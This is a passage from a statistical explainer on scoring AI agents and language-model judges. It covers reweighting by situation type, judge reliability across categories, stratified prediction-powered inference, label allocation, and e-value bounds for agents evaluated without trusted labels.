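All these methods require an observed outcome, known probabilities for every random event that the evaluator corrects for, and a value function, which can be wrong but which the evaluator must fix before seeing those events. To see why the probabilities must be correct, suppose an evaluator of Montgomery's endgame believes that Blue rolls a double one time in five instead of one in six, and otherwise has exact values. The calculated average before the first roll is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40%, so the luck is +60 points for a double and −15 for any other roll. Under the true probabilities, the luck averages −2.5 points instead of zero, so Blue's adjusted winning chance is 40% instead of 37.5%.

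If the evaluator knows only some of the probabilities, they can correct for those events and leave the rest of the luck in the result. AIVAT does this when a player's strategy is unknown. The score stays unbiased but is noisier than it would be with all the corrections.

Chess has no dice or cards, so there is no luck of this kind to subtract unless a player chooses moves at random with known probabilities. In medicine, chance plays a large part, but nobody knows the exact probability that a patient will recover after a given decision. An evaluator could estimate the probabilities with a predictive model, but the model's errors would bias the score, as the wrong probability of a double did. An answer to an open question may have no later outcome, so the evaluator has only the reference's verdict or a trusted label.

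## How reliability changes with the type of situation

Most of the calculations so far assume the reference has a single error rate. But a chess engine may evaluate quiet positions accurately and misjudge sharp ones, where one careless move can lose the game, and a language-model judge may grade factual answers well and mathematics badly. An evaluator can allow for this by sorting decisions into situation types before scoring them, then estimating the agent's loss and the reference's error separately for each type. This also makes comparisons between agents fairer, because agents rarely face the same mix of situations.

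### A better agent with a worse score

Suppose two chess programs have the following average losses, in pawns per move:

| | Loss in quiet positions | Loss in sharp positions | Share of quiet positions | Overall loss | Loss with 70% quiet positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.020 | 0.100 | 90% | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Agent B | 0.015 | 0.080 | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.0345 |

B is better in both types of position, but its overall loss is higher because half of its positions are sharp, compared with a tenth of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The last column removes it by giving both agents the same mix:

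reweighted loss = sum over types of (share of the type in the common mix × agent's loss in that type)

For A this is 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 0.100 = 0.044. B has the lower loss in each type, so it ranks above A whenever both are scored on the same mix. Often the ranking depends on the mix. For example, an agent C that loses 0.01 in quiet positions and 0.12 in sharp ones ranks above A only if more than two thirds of the positions are quiet. The evaluator should therefore choose the mix in advance, ideally the one the agent will meet in use, and report the loss in each type alongside the total.

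Reweighting makes the score less precise when an agent has few decisions in a type that counts heavily. Suppose A made 1,000 moves, 900 of them in quiet positions, and the standard deviation of its losses is 0.05 in quiet positions and 0.30 in sharp ones. The standard error is about 0.003 with A's own mix and 0.009 with the common one, because 100 sharp positions now carry 30% of the weight. The reweighted gap between A and B is only 0.0095, which is too small to establish from these data that B is better. If A had never faced a sharp position, reweighting could not provide an estimate of its average loss in sharp positions.

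The table shows true losses, which a fallible reference can distort by different amounts in different types of position. If the engine overstates losses by 0.005 in quiet positions and by 0.03 in sharp ones, A's overall apparent loss is 0.0355 and B's is 0.065. The gap in favour of the worse agent grows from 0.0195 to 0.0295. To correct this, the evaluator needs trusted labels from both types to estimate the bias in each, and has to subtract that bias from each type's apparent loss before combining the losses.

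### Capablanca and simple positions

Capablanca's low average loss may partly reflect this effect. Guid and Bratko also measured how complex each world champion's positions were. A position counted as complex if the engine changed its preferred move as it searched deeper and its evaluation of the position changed considerably with each new move. By this measure, Capablanca tended towards simple positions.

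The earlier checks with other engines and greater depths can't show how much this helped him, because every engine scored the same positions. Measuring that requires comparing the champions' losses within each level of complexity. But the positions rated most complex are also those where the engine's scores are least certain, so a player's apparent loss could be higher there because the player made more mistakes, the engine did, or both.

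Reweighting also leaves out the agent's skill at reaching positions that are easy to play well, which may have mattered. A chess player partly chooses which positions to face, and steering a game towards easier ones can be good strategy. A reweighted loss measures only how well the agent chooses once it is in a position.

### Difficulty in solved chess endings

Chess endings with exact solutions let researchers study difficulty without errors in the reference. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) took positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million tournament games between top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result under perfect play. After removing positions where no blunder was possible, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000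 by top players.

They then tested whether the player's skill (measured by Elo rating), the time left on the clock, or the difficulty of the position best predicts a blunder. Features describing difficulty predicted blunders much better than skill or time did. This is striking because a player rated 400 points above an opponent normally wins about 91% of the available points. The result comes from simple endings, and the online games they used allowed each player only three minutes, so the relative importance of these factors may differ elsewhere. But it suggests that two agents' error rates can easily differ because of the positions they faced.

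The study uses two basic measures of difficulty: the number of legal moves and the number of those moves that are blunders. Two kinds of position were especially common, those with at most three possible blunders and those where every move but one was a blunder. With 20 legal moves, a player choosing at random would blunder 95% of the time in the second kind and at most 15% of the time in the first. Treating all endings as one type of situation would therefore mix very easy decisions with very hard ones.

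### Defining the types

Both measures can be calculated before the player moves, as any measure used to define a situation type must be. If the agent's choice influences the type, two agents facing the same situation can be assigned different types, which makes comparing them unfair. "Positions where the agent disagreed with the engine" is therefore not a valid type. Suitable features include the subject of a question, its language, the number of options, and the amount of information available.

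Nobody can count the true blunders in unsolved positions, so an evaluator may have to use the reference's own values to decide which positions are sharp. Sorting the positions with one engine and scoring them with another is then safer, or at least using a separate run with fresh noise. Otherwise, an overestimate of one move can both make the position look sharp and raise the agent's apparent loss.

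The number of trusted labels limits how many types of situation can be assessed separately. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within ±5 points takes roughly 140 labels, so doing this for ten types would take about 1,400. A few broad types that plausibly differ in reliability are more useful than many narrow ones.

### How language-model judges vary between categories

Several studies from 2026 report that language-model judges are more reliable on some tasks than others, but most of these studies have too little data in each category to show which tasks.

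Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but varied widely by category:

| Category | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 32% |
| Ethics | 0% | 27% |
| Knowledge and roleplay | under 5% | under 5% |

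The ten categories had only two to four questions each, 29 in total, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Yagubyan also reports that category explained about 31% of the variation in flip rates, and concludes that the type of task matters much more than the choice of judge. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting 29 questions into ten categories at random would explain up to 9/28, or 32%, of the variation on average. A low flip rate shows only that a judge gives repeatable verdicts, not that they are accurate.

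Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared judges' scores with those of people. Two small open models and nine human annotators rated 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human score:

| Category | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
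| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Each category contained 60 answers to 20 questions. If all 60 answers are independent, the 95% intervals for mathematics are about −0.23 to 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.29 to 0.67 for Qwen, so the two judges appear to differ. If the three answers to each question are so alike that they count as one, the intervals widen to about −0.42 to 0.46 for LLaMA and 0.08 to 0.77 for Qwen, and overlap considerably.

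Correlation can also be low because the answers in a category are all about equally good, even if the judge's scores are close to the human ones. Qwen's scores were closest to the human average in instruction following, where they typically differed by 16.4 points out of 100, but the correlation there was only 0.154. Correcting scores by type requires the judge's average error in each type, because correlation doesn't show how far to move the score.

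A larger study found that the pattern depends on the judge and on what it assesses. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess answers to questions about violence and similar harms, and answers giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. They translated each answer from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged safety more consistently in the violence group (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80) than in the advice group (0.46). The researchers conclude that judges are generally less reliable on advice. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent on advice for four of the six criteria, including helpfulness (0.77 against 0.42).

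Raw agreement alone would have hidden much of this. Command-A gave matching safety verdicts on advice 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly all the answers the same verdict. Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare, so it helps to report raw agreement as well as alpha.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cases that people find hard can be used to find a judge's weak spots. Seventeen open models and eight human raters scored 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. A statistical model predicted each score from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the quality being rated. The researchers called a case hard for a group if the group's scores were further from these predictions than in the group's median case.

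| Quality being rated | Cases hard for people | Cases hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Across individual cases, the correlation between human and model hardness was only about 0.1, so human difficulty is a poor guide to where these judges need checking. Each group had its own threshold, set so that half of its cases counted as hard. The percentages therefore do not show that models were less accurate than people at judging consistency. The statistical model also gives each summary a single overall quality, so a well-written summary with false claims can count as hard even if every rater agrees about it.

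### Where experts agree and where they don't

When a panel supplies the labels, cases can usefully be grouped by how much the experts agree. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine conditions. They used the majority verdict as the reference and scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it.

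Their theory is that a new expert will match the majority about as often as the panel members did. If three of the five radiologists chose a label, a sixth should choose it about 60% of the time. Tossing a coin would match it 50% of the time, so a real expert would beat chance by only about 10 points. When the panel is unanimous, the difference approaches 50 points.

The three radiologists came close to these predictions, with 95% accuracy on cases with nearly complete agreement and 63% on cases where the panel split three to two. The gap between people and models also depended on agreement. The researchers measured detection of medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive verdicts that are right. On the clear cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than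 0.22 lower. On the most divided cases, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the four models averaged about 0.76.

An overall score can therefore make a model look nearly as good as an expert because the set contains many divided cases. Suppose an expert matches the panel on 95% of clear cases and a model on 75%, and both match it on 60% of divided ones. The expert scores 88% overall and the model 72% if 80% of the cases are clear, but 67% and 63% if only 20% are. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when experts' own scores are low. The separate results still measure agreement with the panel, not accuracy, and the panel's majority verdict is least dependable on the divided cases.

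F1 also depends on how common a condition is. If an expert matches the majority 90% of the time on both positive and negative cases, the expected F1 is 0.90 when half the cases are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are. F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between types with different shares of positive cases. Scores from small groups are also unreliable. With 12 divided cases, an expert with an expected accuracy of 60% has a 23% chance of matching the panel on at least nine.

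### Types with few labels

When a type has few labels, its own error rate is noisy, but the overall rate may not apply to it. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each type's estimate towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × type's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + sampling variance of the type's own rate)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across types. A type's estimate stays closer to its own data when the types differ more or when that type has more labels.

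Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time on average, and its error rate varies between types of situation with a standard deviation τ of 8 percentage points. In one type, it is wrong on 3 of 10 labelled decisions, or 30%. Using the average rate for the sampling variance gives 0.12 × 0.88 / 10 = 0.0106, so the weight on the type's own rate is w = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0106) = 0.38. The pooled estimate is 0.38 × 30% + 0.62 × 12% = 18.8%. If the judge had been wrong on 60 of 200 decisions, w would be 0.92 and the estimate 28.6%.

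The evaluator can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed rates across types and subtracting their average sampling variance, using zero if the difference is negative. With only three or four types, this estimate is very rough, and trying several values of τ will show how much the final estimate depends on it.

Pooling reduces the average error over all types, but it biases the estimate for a type that really is unusual. If the judge fails badly on rare medical emergencies, pooling will make it look better there than it is. For a type where mistakes are especially harmful, the evaluator should collect more labels instead of relying on pooling. The same method applies separately to sensitivity and specificity, since a judge can be lenient in one type and strict in another.

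### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average score with a random sample of trusted labels, can also work type by type. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ within each group of decisions, or stratum, and weight the results by the size of the group:

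estimate = sum over types of share × [labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled − pass rate on labelled decisions)]

Each type has its own λ, so the evaluator can rely on the judge where it is good and nearly ignore it where it is poor. Suppose 80% of decisions are easy and 20% are hard:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate on labelled decisions | 93% | 75% |
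| Judge's pass rate on unlabelled decisions | 92% | 80% |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Corrected accuracy | 94.5% | 62% |

The overall estimate is 0.8 × 94.5% + 0.2 × 62% = 88%. Its variance is

sum over types of share² × [residual variance / m + λ² × variance of the verdicts / n]

where m and n are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled decisions in the type, and the residual is the trusted label minus λ times the judge's verdict.

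Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this variance is never larger than that of ordinary PPI++ if each type gets labels in proportion to its size. The two variances are equal only if the average label and the average verdict are the same in every type. Labeling in proportion helps because it fixes how many easy and hard decisions the sample contains, so a chance excess of hard ones can't distort the estimate.

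The stratified method was tested on summaries, answers with cited sources, and photographs of galaxies, with each set sorted into ten groups by the automatic judge's score. Compared with using the labels alone, ordinary PPI++ made the intervals up to about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower, respectively, and the stratified method made them up to about 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. On the summaries, 300 human ratings with the judge gave roughly the same precision as 600 without it.

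These groups depend on the judge's score for the agent's answer, so they don't meet the earlier requirement for situation types. They still work for estimating one agent's average, because the evaluator knows each group's share of all the answers and weights it accordingly. But reweighting two agents to the same mix of judge scores would be a mistake, because the better agent should have more high-scoring answers.

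### Dividing the labels between types

Equal or proportional numbers of labels are not always the best choice. The variance is smallest when each type's share of the labels is proportional to

size of the type × standard deviation of its residuals

This rule, known as Neyman allocation, sends more labels to types that are common or hard to predict.

Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 labels to correct an engine's average loss. Quiet positions make up 80% of the total and have residuals with a standard deviation of 10 centipawns. Sharp positions make up 20%, with a standard deviation of 40. The products are 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 40 = 8, so each type should get 100 labels. If there are so many unlabelled positions that their contribution to the variance is negligible, the results are:

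| Labels for quiet and sharp positions | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 40 (proportional) | 0.64 × 100/160 + 0.04 × 1,600/40 = 2.00 | ±2.8 centipawns |
| 100 and 100 (best) | 0.64 × 100/100 + 0.04 × 1,600/100 = 1.28 | ±2.2 centipawns |
| 178 and 22 (sharp positions misjudged) | 0.64 × 100/178 + 0.04 × 1,600/22 = 3.27 | ±3.5 centipawns |

The best division makes 200 labels as useful as about 312 divided proportionally, but the evaluator has to guess the standard deviations before collecting the labels. In the last row, the evaluator wrongly guessed that residuals in sharp positions had a standard deviation of only 5, which makes the variance 63% higher than with proportional division.

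The rule is also designed only for estimating the overall average. An evaluator who wants to report each type separately needs enough labels for every type, including small ones that contribute little to the total.

### Separating the gains from sampling and from correction

A stratified method can improve an estimate by choosing a better sample or by correcting the result, but comparing complete methods does not show which step helped. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the two steps separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026). They hid the labels in four datasets that people had already fully labelled, then repeatedly simulated an evaluator who could obtain only some of those labels. Three of the datasets recorded which of two answers people preferred, and the fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems.

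Their baseline sorts the items into ten groups by the judge's score, takes a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, averages the human labels within each group, and weights those averages by group size. The judge's scores guide the sampling but don't enter the final calculation. Without these groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system.

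Adding a correction then helped very little. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated with all the hidden labels, reduced the error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%. Both steps use the same information, so once the sample contains the right number of high-scoring and low-scoring items, correcting with the score adds little. On the preference data, a fitted linear correction reduced the error by 5% to 38% without score groups, but changed it by less than 1% with ten groups.

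The tests also support sharing information between groups. When Liu and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each of the small groups in the preference data, the error rose by between 2.7% and 8.6%. A correction shared across groups raised it by at most 1%.

Sampling some groups at higher rates than others had much larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to predict where human labels would vary most, and collected more labels there. Compared with proportional sampling, this halved the error for one AttributedQA system and raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge gave one group scores close to 1, so the predicted variation was almost zero and the group got 5 labels instead of 25. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers. When the judge is overconfident about a group, this method can therefore assign it too few labels.

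A small pilot sample can reveal such groups, but it uses some of the available labels. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their labels on a pilot to decide where the rest should go. On AttributedQA, this did worse for all 19 systems than using the judge's confidence. Averaging the numbers from the pilot with those from the judge's confidence did better than the judge's confidence alone for 17 of the 19. But the usual 95% intervals for this method contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot's results influenced both the sample and the weights.

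More precise scores also didn't guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's confidence reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, it picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

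Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are scarce. With 100 labels spread across 40 groups in one dataset, 30 groups received only two labels each, too few to estimate each group's variance reliably. Evaluators who already have relevant labelled data can simulate more elaborate methods on it to see whether they are worthwhile.

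### Choosing types after seeing the results

An evaluator who looks through enough types of situation will find one where the agent or the judge seems unusually bad. If a judge has the same error rate everywhere and someone checks 20 types for a difference, using independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who wants to make an agent look good could also merge and split types until the reweighted score is favorable.

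Yagubyan's comparison of "easy" and "hard" questions has a related problem. Questions with an average flip rate below 10% counted as easy and the rest as hard. The easy questions averaged 2.9% and the hard ones 23.6%, but the groups had to differ because the flip rate defined them. The questions probably vary in difficulty, since some verdicts never changed and others changed about half the time, but the split isn't evidence of that. An evaluator also can't use the split to predict how many runs a new question needs.

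An evaluator could solve the first problem by using half the runs to sort the questions and the other half to measure their flip rates. More generally, an evaluator can look for useful types in one part of the data and estimate the error rates on another. The surest approach is to write down the types, the common mix and the rule for pooling before any scoring. Types noticed later can still be worth reporting as suggestions to test on new data.

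### Applying error rates to a new mix of cases

Overall sensitivity and specificity are averages over types of situation, so they can change when the mix of types changes, even if the judge behaves as before on each type. Specificity depends on the mix among *bad* decisions, which usually includes a larger share of hard cases than the full set does.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% everywhere, but a specificity of 90% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. In an old calibration set, 80% of the bad decisions were on easy cases, so the overall specificity was 84%. A new agent faces 40% easy cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and 60% hard ones, where it is right 70% of the time. Its true accuracy is 80%, and the judge passes 83.4% of its decisions. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old overall rates gives

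(0.834 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.84 − 1) = 85.3%

This estimate is more than 5 points too high, because 90% of the new agent's mistakes are on hard cases, where the judge misses many of them. Correcting each type of case separately gives 95% for easy cases and 70% for hard ones, which combine to the true 80%.

Using separate error rates for each type of situation solves the problem only if the rates within each type stay the same for the new agent. They can change, as they did for the two models whose Youden's J differed clearly in biology but not in mathematics. A new agent may make subtler mistakes than the old one on cases that look equally hard. Before reusing old error rates, the evaluator should label some of the new agent's decisions in each type, starting with the types that contribute most to the score, and check that the judge still errs about as often.

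## Scoring decisions without any trusted labels

The corrections so far need either some trusted labels or a final result that nobody has to judge, and sometimes an evaluator has neither. Suppose a coding agent redesigns a website so that more visitors sign up. Whether a change works depends on the sign-up rate among all future visitors, which nobody can observe. No expert knows the answer either, and an experiment gives only a noisy estimate. (Dawid–Skene models also work without trusted labels, but they need several experts whose errors are independent.)

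The evaluator has to consider how strong the evidence for each change is, not just count the changes that did better in their experiments. If an agent makes 50 changes that have no effect, about 25 of them will look like improvements by chance.

### E-values

An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation". *Safe Testing* (2019) compares an e-value to the payout of a ticket that costs $1. If the hypothesis is true, buying such tickets makes no profit on average, so a large payout suggests that the hypothesis is false.

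When a hypothesis is true, its e-value is 20 or more at most 5% of the time. If this happened more often, those values alone would bring the average above 1. In general, the probability that a true hypothesis's e-value reaches 1/α is at most α.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, build an e-value from a series of bets. Each step of a trial compares a treated patient with an untreated one. The evaluator starts with $1 and each time bets 37% of the current money on the treatment. The money grows by a factor of 1.37 if only the treated patient responds, shrinks by a factor of 0.63 if only the untreated patient does, and otherwise stays the same. If the treatment has no effect, the first two results are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the money is an e-value against the hypothesis of no effect.

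The evaluator can check the money after every patient and stop at any time, because no stopping rule makes fair bets profitable on average. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. Confidence sequences gave the same kind of protection in poker.

The guarantee requires the evaluator to fix each bet before seeing its result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that using the reciprocal of a p-value breaks this rule, because it is like choosing the best bet in hindsight.

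A small e-value is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a bettor who never risks any money ends with $1, however false the hypothesis is. An evaluator who wants to measure evidence both for and against the hypothesis therefore needs two e-values.

### A pair of e-values for each decision

Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, use such pairs to score an agent. They define its quality as

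quality = sum over decisions of cᵢ × θᵢ

where θᵢ is 1 if decision i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Nobody observes θᵢ. The weight cᵢ says how much the decision counts. With M decisions, setting every weight to 1/M makes quality the share of correct decisions. The evaluator can also let the weights depend on what happened, for example by counting only the changes that the agent kept.

Each decision gets one e-value against the hypothesis that it is correct, e, and another against the hypothesis that it is incorrect, ē. For the website, suppose each test shows the old version to one visitor and the new version to another. A change is correct if the new version's sign-up rate is at least as high as the old one's. Both e-values start at 1, and one of Cho and colleagues' constructions multiplies them by these factors after each test:

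| Who signs up | Factor for e | Factor for ē |
|---|---|---|
| Only the visitor to the new version | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Only the visitor to the old version | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Both or neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If both versions have a sign-up rate of 50%, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.44 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 1. If they share any other rate, the average factor is slightly lower.

Now suppose the agent makes four changes and the evaluator runs 30 tests on each:

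| Change | Only new | Only old | Both or neither | e | ē |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 0.002 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 17 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 17 | 25.4 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Change 1 is almost certainly an improvement, and change 2 probably is. Change 3 almost certainly isn't, and the tests of change 4 are inconclusive.

### Upper and lower bounds

A simple version of the method turns each pair into two contributions:

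upper contribution = max(0, (10 − e) / 9)

lower contribution = min(1, (ē − 1) / 9)

| Change | Upper contribution | Lower contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 1.09 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The estimated bounds on the share of correct changes are therefore 32% and 83%.

The upper bound works because each change's contribution is, on average, no lower than the true value of θ. If a change is correct, its e averages at most 1, so (10 − e)/9 averages at least 1. If the change is incorrect, its contribution is still at least 0. Contributions above 1 make up for correct changes that get a high e by chance. The lower bound works the same way with the roles reversed.

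The full upper-bound estimator adds up

max(cᵢ − wᵢ(eᵢ − 1), −w̄ᵢ(ēᵢ − 1))

over all decisions. The weights wᵢ and w̄ᵢ can be any non-negative numbers that the evaluator fixes before seeing the evidence they multiply. The example uses wᵢ = cᵢ/9 and w̄ᵢ = 0. Cho and colleagues prove that fixed weights of this kind never give a higher upper bound than Storey's estimator, an older method based on p-values, when the p-values come from the same e-values. In the example the improvement is less than one percentage point.

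These bounds are correct on average over many repetitions, but in a single evaluation the upper bound can fall below the true quality. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for each evaluation needs a confidence set.

### The confidence set

Four changes can be correct or incorrect in 16 combinations. For each combination, the evaluator takes e for every change that is correct in that combination and ē for every change that is incorrect, then averages the four numbers. This average is an e-value against the combination, even if the decisions influenced one another. A 90% confidence set leaves out every combination whose average is 10 or more.

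Every combination that treats change 1 as incorrect includes its ē of 57.2, so the evaluator rejects all eight. The highest total among the other eight is about 31, so the evaluator rejects none of those. Any number of changes 2, 3 and 4 could therefore be correct, from none to all three, and the confidence set for the share of correct changes is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

The set still includes 100% even though change 3 did very badly. On its own, an e-value of 25.4 would be enough to reject the hypothesis that change 3 is correct, but here the evaluator has divided one stake among four changes. The evaluator can continue testing, and if only the visitor to the old version signs up in each of the next two tests, e for change 3 rises to 52.7 and the set no longer includes 100%.

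The stake has to be divided the same way for every combination, because agents react to experiments. Cho and colleagues construct an agent that makes a good change, sees a false alarm and responds with a bad fix. When they chose the stakes separately for each combination, a 90% set missed the true quality 14.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the stakes were shared.

### Why the method gives bounds

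Change 4 might raise or lower the sign-up rate very slightly, and 30 tests would look almost the same in both cases. If 20 of an agent's 50 changes are like this, its share of correct changes could vary by 40 points without any noticeable difference in the data. An evaluator with trusted labels for a random sample of decisions could estimate how many of the inconclusive changes are correct and give a point estimate of the share, which isn't possible from experiments alone.

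Cho and colleagues prove that some choice of weights brings the average bound as close as desired to the tightest bound the evidence allows. But the best weights depend on how the agent and the experiments behave, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. The researchers chose weights by simulating how the evaluation might continue. A poor simulation makes the bounds wider, but they remain valid.

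### Claude Opus and Claude Haiku on NetworkX

The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had 50 sessions to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with one small change per session. Later sessions built on the changes the model had kept.

To test a change, the researchers ran the old and new code one after the other on a random network that the model had not seen, and compared the running times. They repeated this at least 10 times per change, and stopped when one of the two e-values reached 100 or after 150 pairs of runs. A change counted as correct if it reduced the geometric mean running time by at least a chosen percentage.

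The share of changes that gave a speed-up of at least 5% was estimated to be at least about 15% for Opus and at most 11% for Haiku. Opus also had the higher estimates at every other threshold. The 90% confidence sets excluded zero for both models even at a threshold of 10%, so each model made some substantial improvements. Cho and colleagues show the widths of these sets only in a graph.

The evidence that Opus is better is weaker than the gap between 15% and 11% suggests. On 50 changes, a gap of 4 percentage points is only two changes, and both figures are bounds on an average, not confidence limits. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the models. Each model made only one series of changes, and the confidence sets describe only those series, not how the model would do if it started again.

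The tests have two limitations. The researchers timed each change on the kind of task it was supposed to speed up, according to the model's output, so they could miss slowdowns in other tasks. The e-values are also exact only if the logarithms of the running-time ratios follow a normal distribution. Otherwise they are approximations that improve with more runs, but testing could stop after 10 pairs. Cho and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not as a rigorous evaluation of the models.

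### The cost in experiments

Testing 50 changes with up to 150 pairs each takes up to 7,500 pairs of runs per model. This is easy with a short computer program, but not with experiments on customers or patients. In Sokolova and Sokolov's example, 35% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients respond, and reaching an e-value of 40 takes about 131 pairs. Halving the difference between the response rates would require roughly four times as many.

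The number of decisions matters less. If the stake is divided equally among 50 decisions, settling one at the 90% level requires an e-value of 500 instead of 10, or about 221 pairs instead of 82 at the growth rate in the trial example. The evaluator can also combine evidence across decisions. If ten changes each have an ē of 50, the evaluator can reject the claim that all ten are incorrect without knowing which are correct.

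The freedom to stop at any time can also reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. With 20 equally spaced checks, the e-value method detected a real treatment effect in 72.3% of simulated trials, compared with 86.1% for a standard method designed for those checks. Sokolova and Sokolov found that the e-value method did better when they checked continuously. An evaluator with a fixed testing schedule may therefore do better with a standard test for a single decision. Bets designed for a much larger or smaller effect than the real one can also miss it.

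### Scoring consistency instead of correctness

Sometimes even an experiment is impossible, for example when each decision is made only once. The evaluator can then check whether an agent's choices are jointly consistent with a stated standard. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses expected utility as the standard. An agent meets it by assigning a probability and a utility (a measure of desirability) to each possible consequence, then choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the right ones.

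Real agents meet this standard only approximately, so Helzner measures how closely they follow it. In his model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(k × expected utility of the option)

where the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. At k = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as k grows it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more and more reliably. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent with k = 20 chooses the better one 88% of the time. (Helzner calls k "SEU sensitivity", which has nothing to do with a judge's sensitivity.) A statistical model estimates k from the choices, together with the agent's probabilities and utilities.

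Helzner tried this on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several gambles to take, making about 300 choices at each of five temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated k fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. It also fell on the insurance claims, so the measure seems to reflect added randomness.

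Claude showed no clear trend on either task, but temperature may still have had an effect. On the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only changes in k of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and even GPT-4o's decline was only about 25.

### Consistently wrong

An agent can score perfectly on consistency and still make the wrong choice every time. Suppose two agents decide whether to send patients with a certain symptom to hospital. Going to hospital has a utility of 0.9. Staying at home has a utility of 1 if the symptom is harmless and 0 if it is serious. Both agents have medical records showing that the symptom is serious in 30% of cases, so staying at home has an expected utility of 0.7.

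The first agent estimates that the symptom is serious in 2% of cases, so it values staying at home at 0.98 and sends every patient home. The second agent uses the correct figure but chooses the wrong option in a random 10% of cases.

| Agent | Consistency with its own beliefs | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief, no random errors | Perfect | 0.20 |
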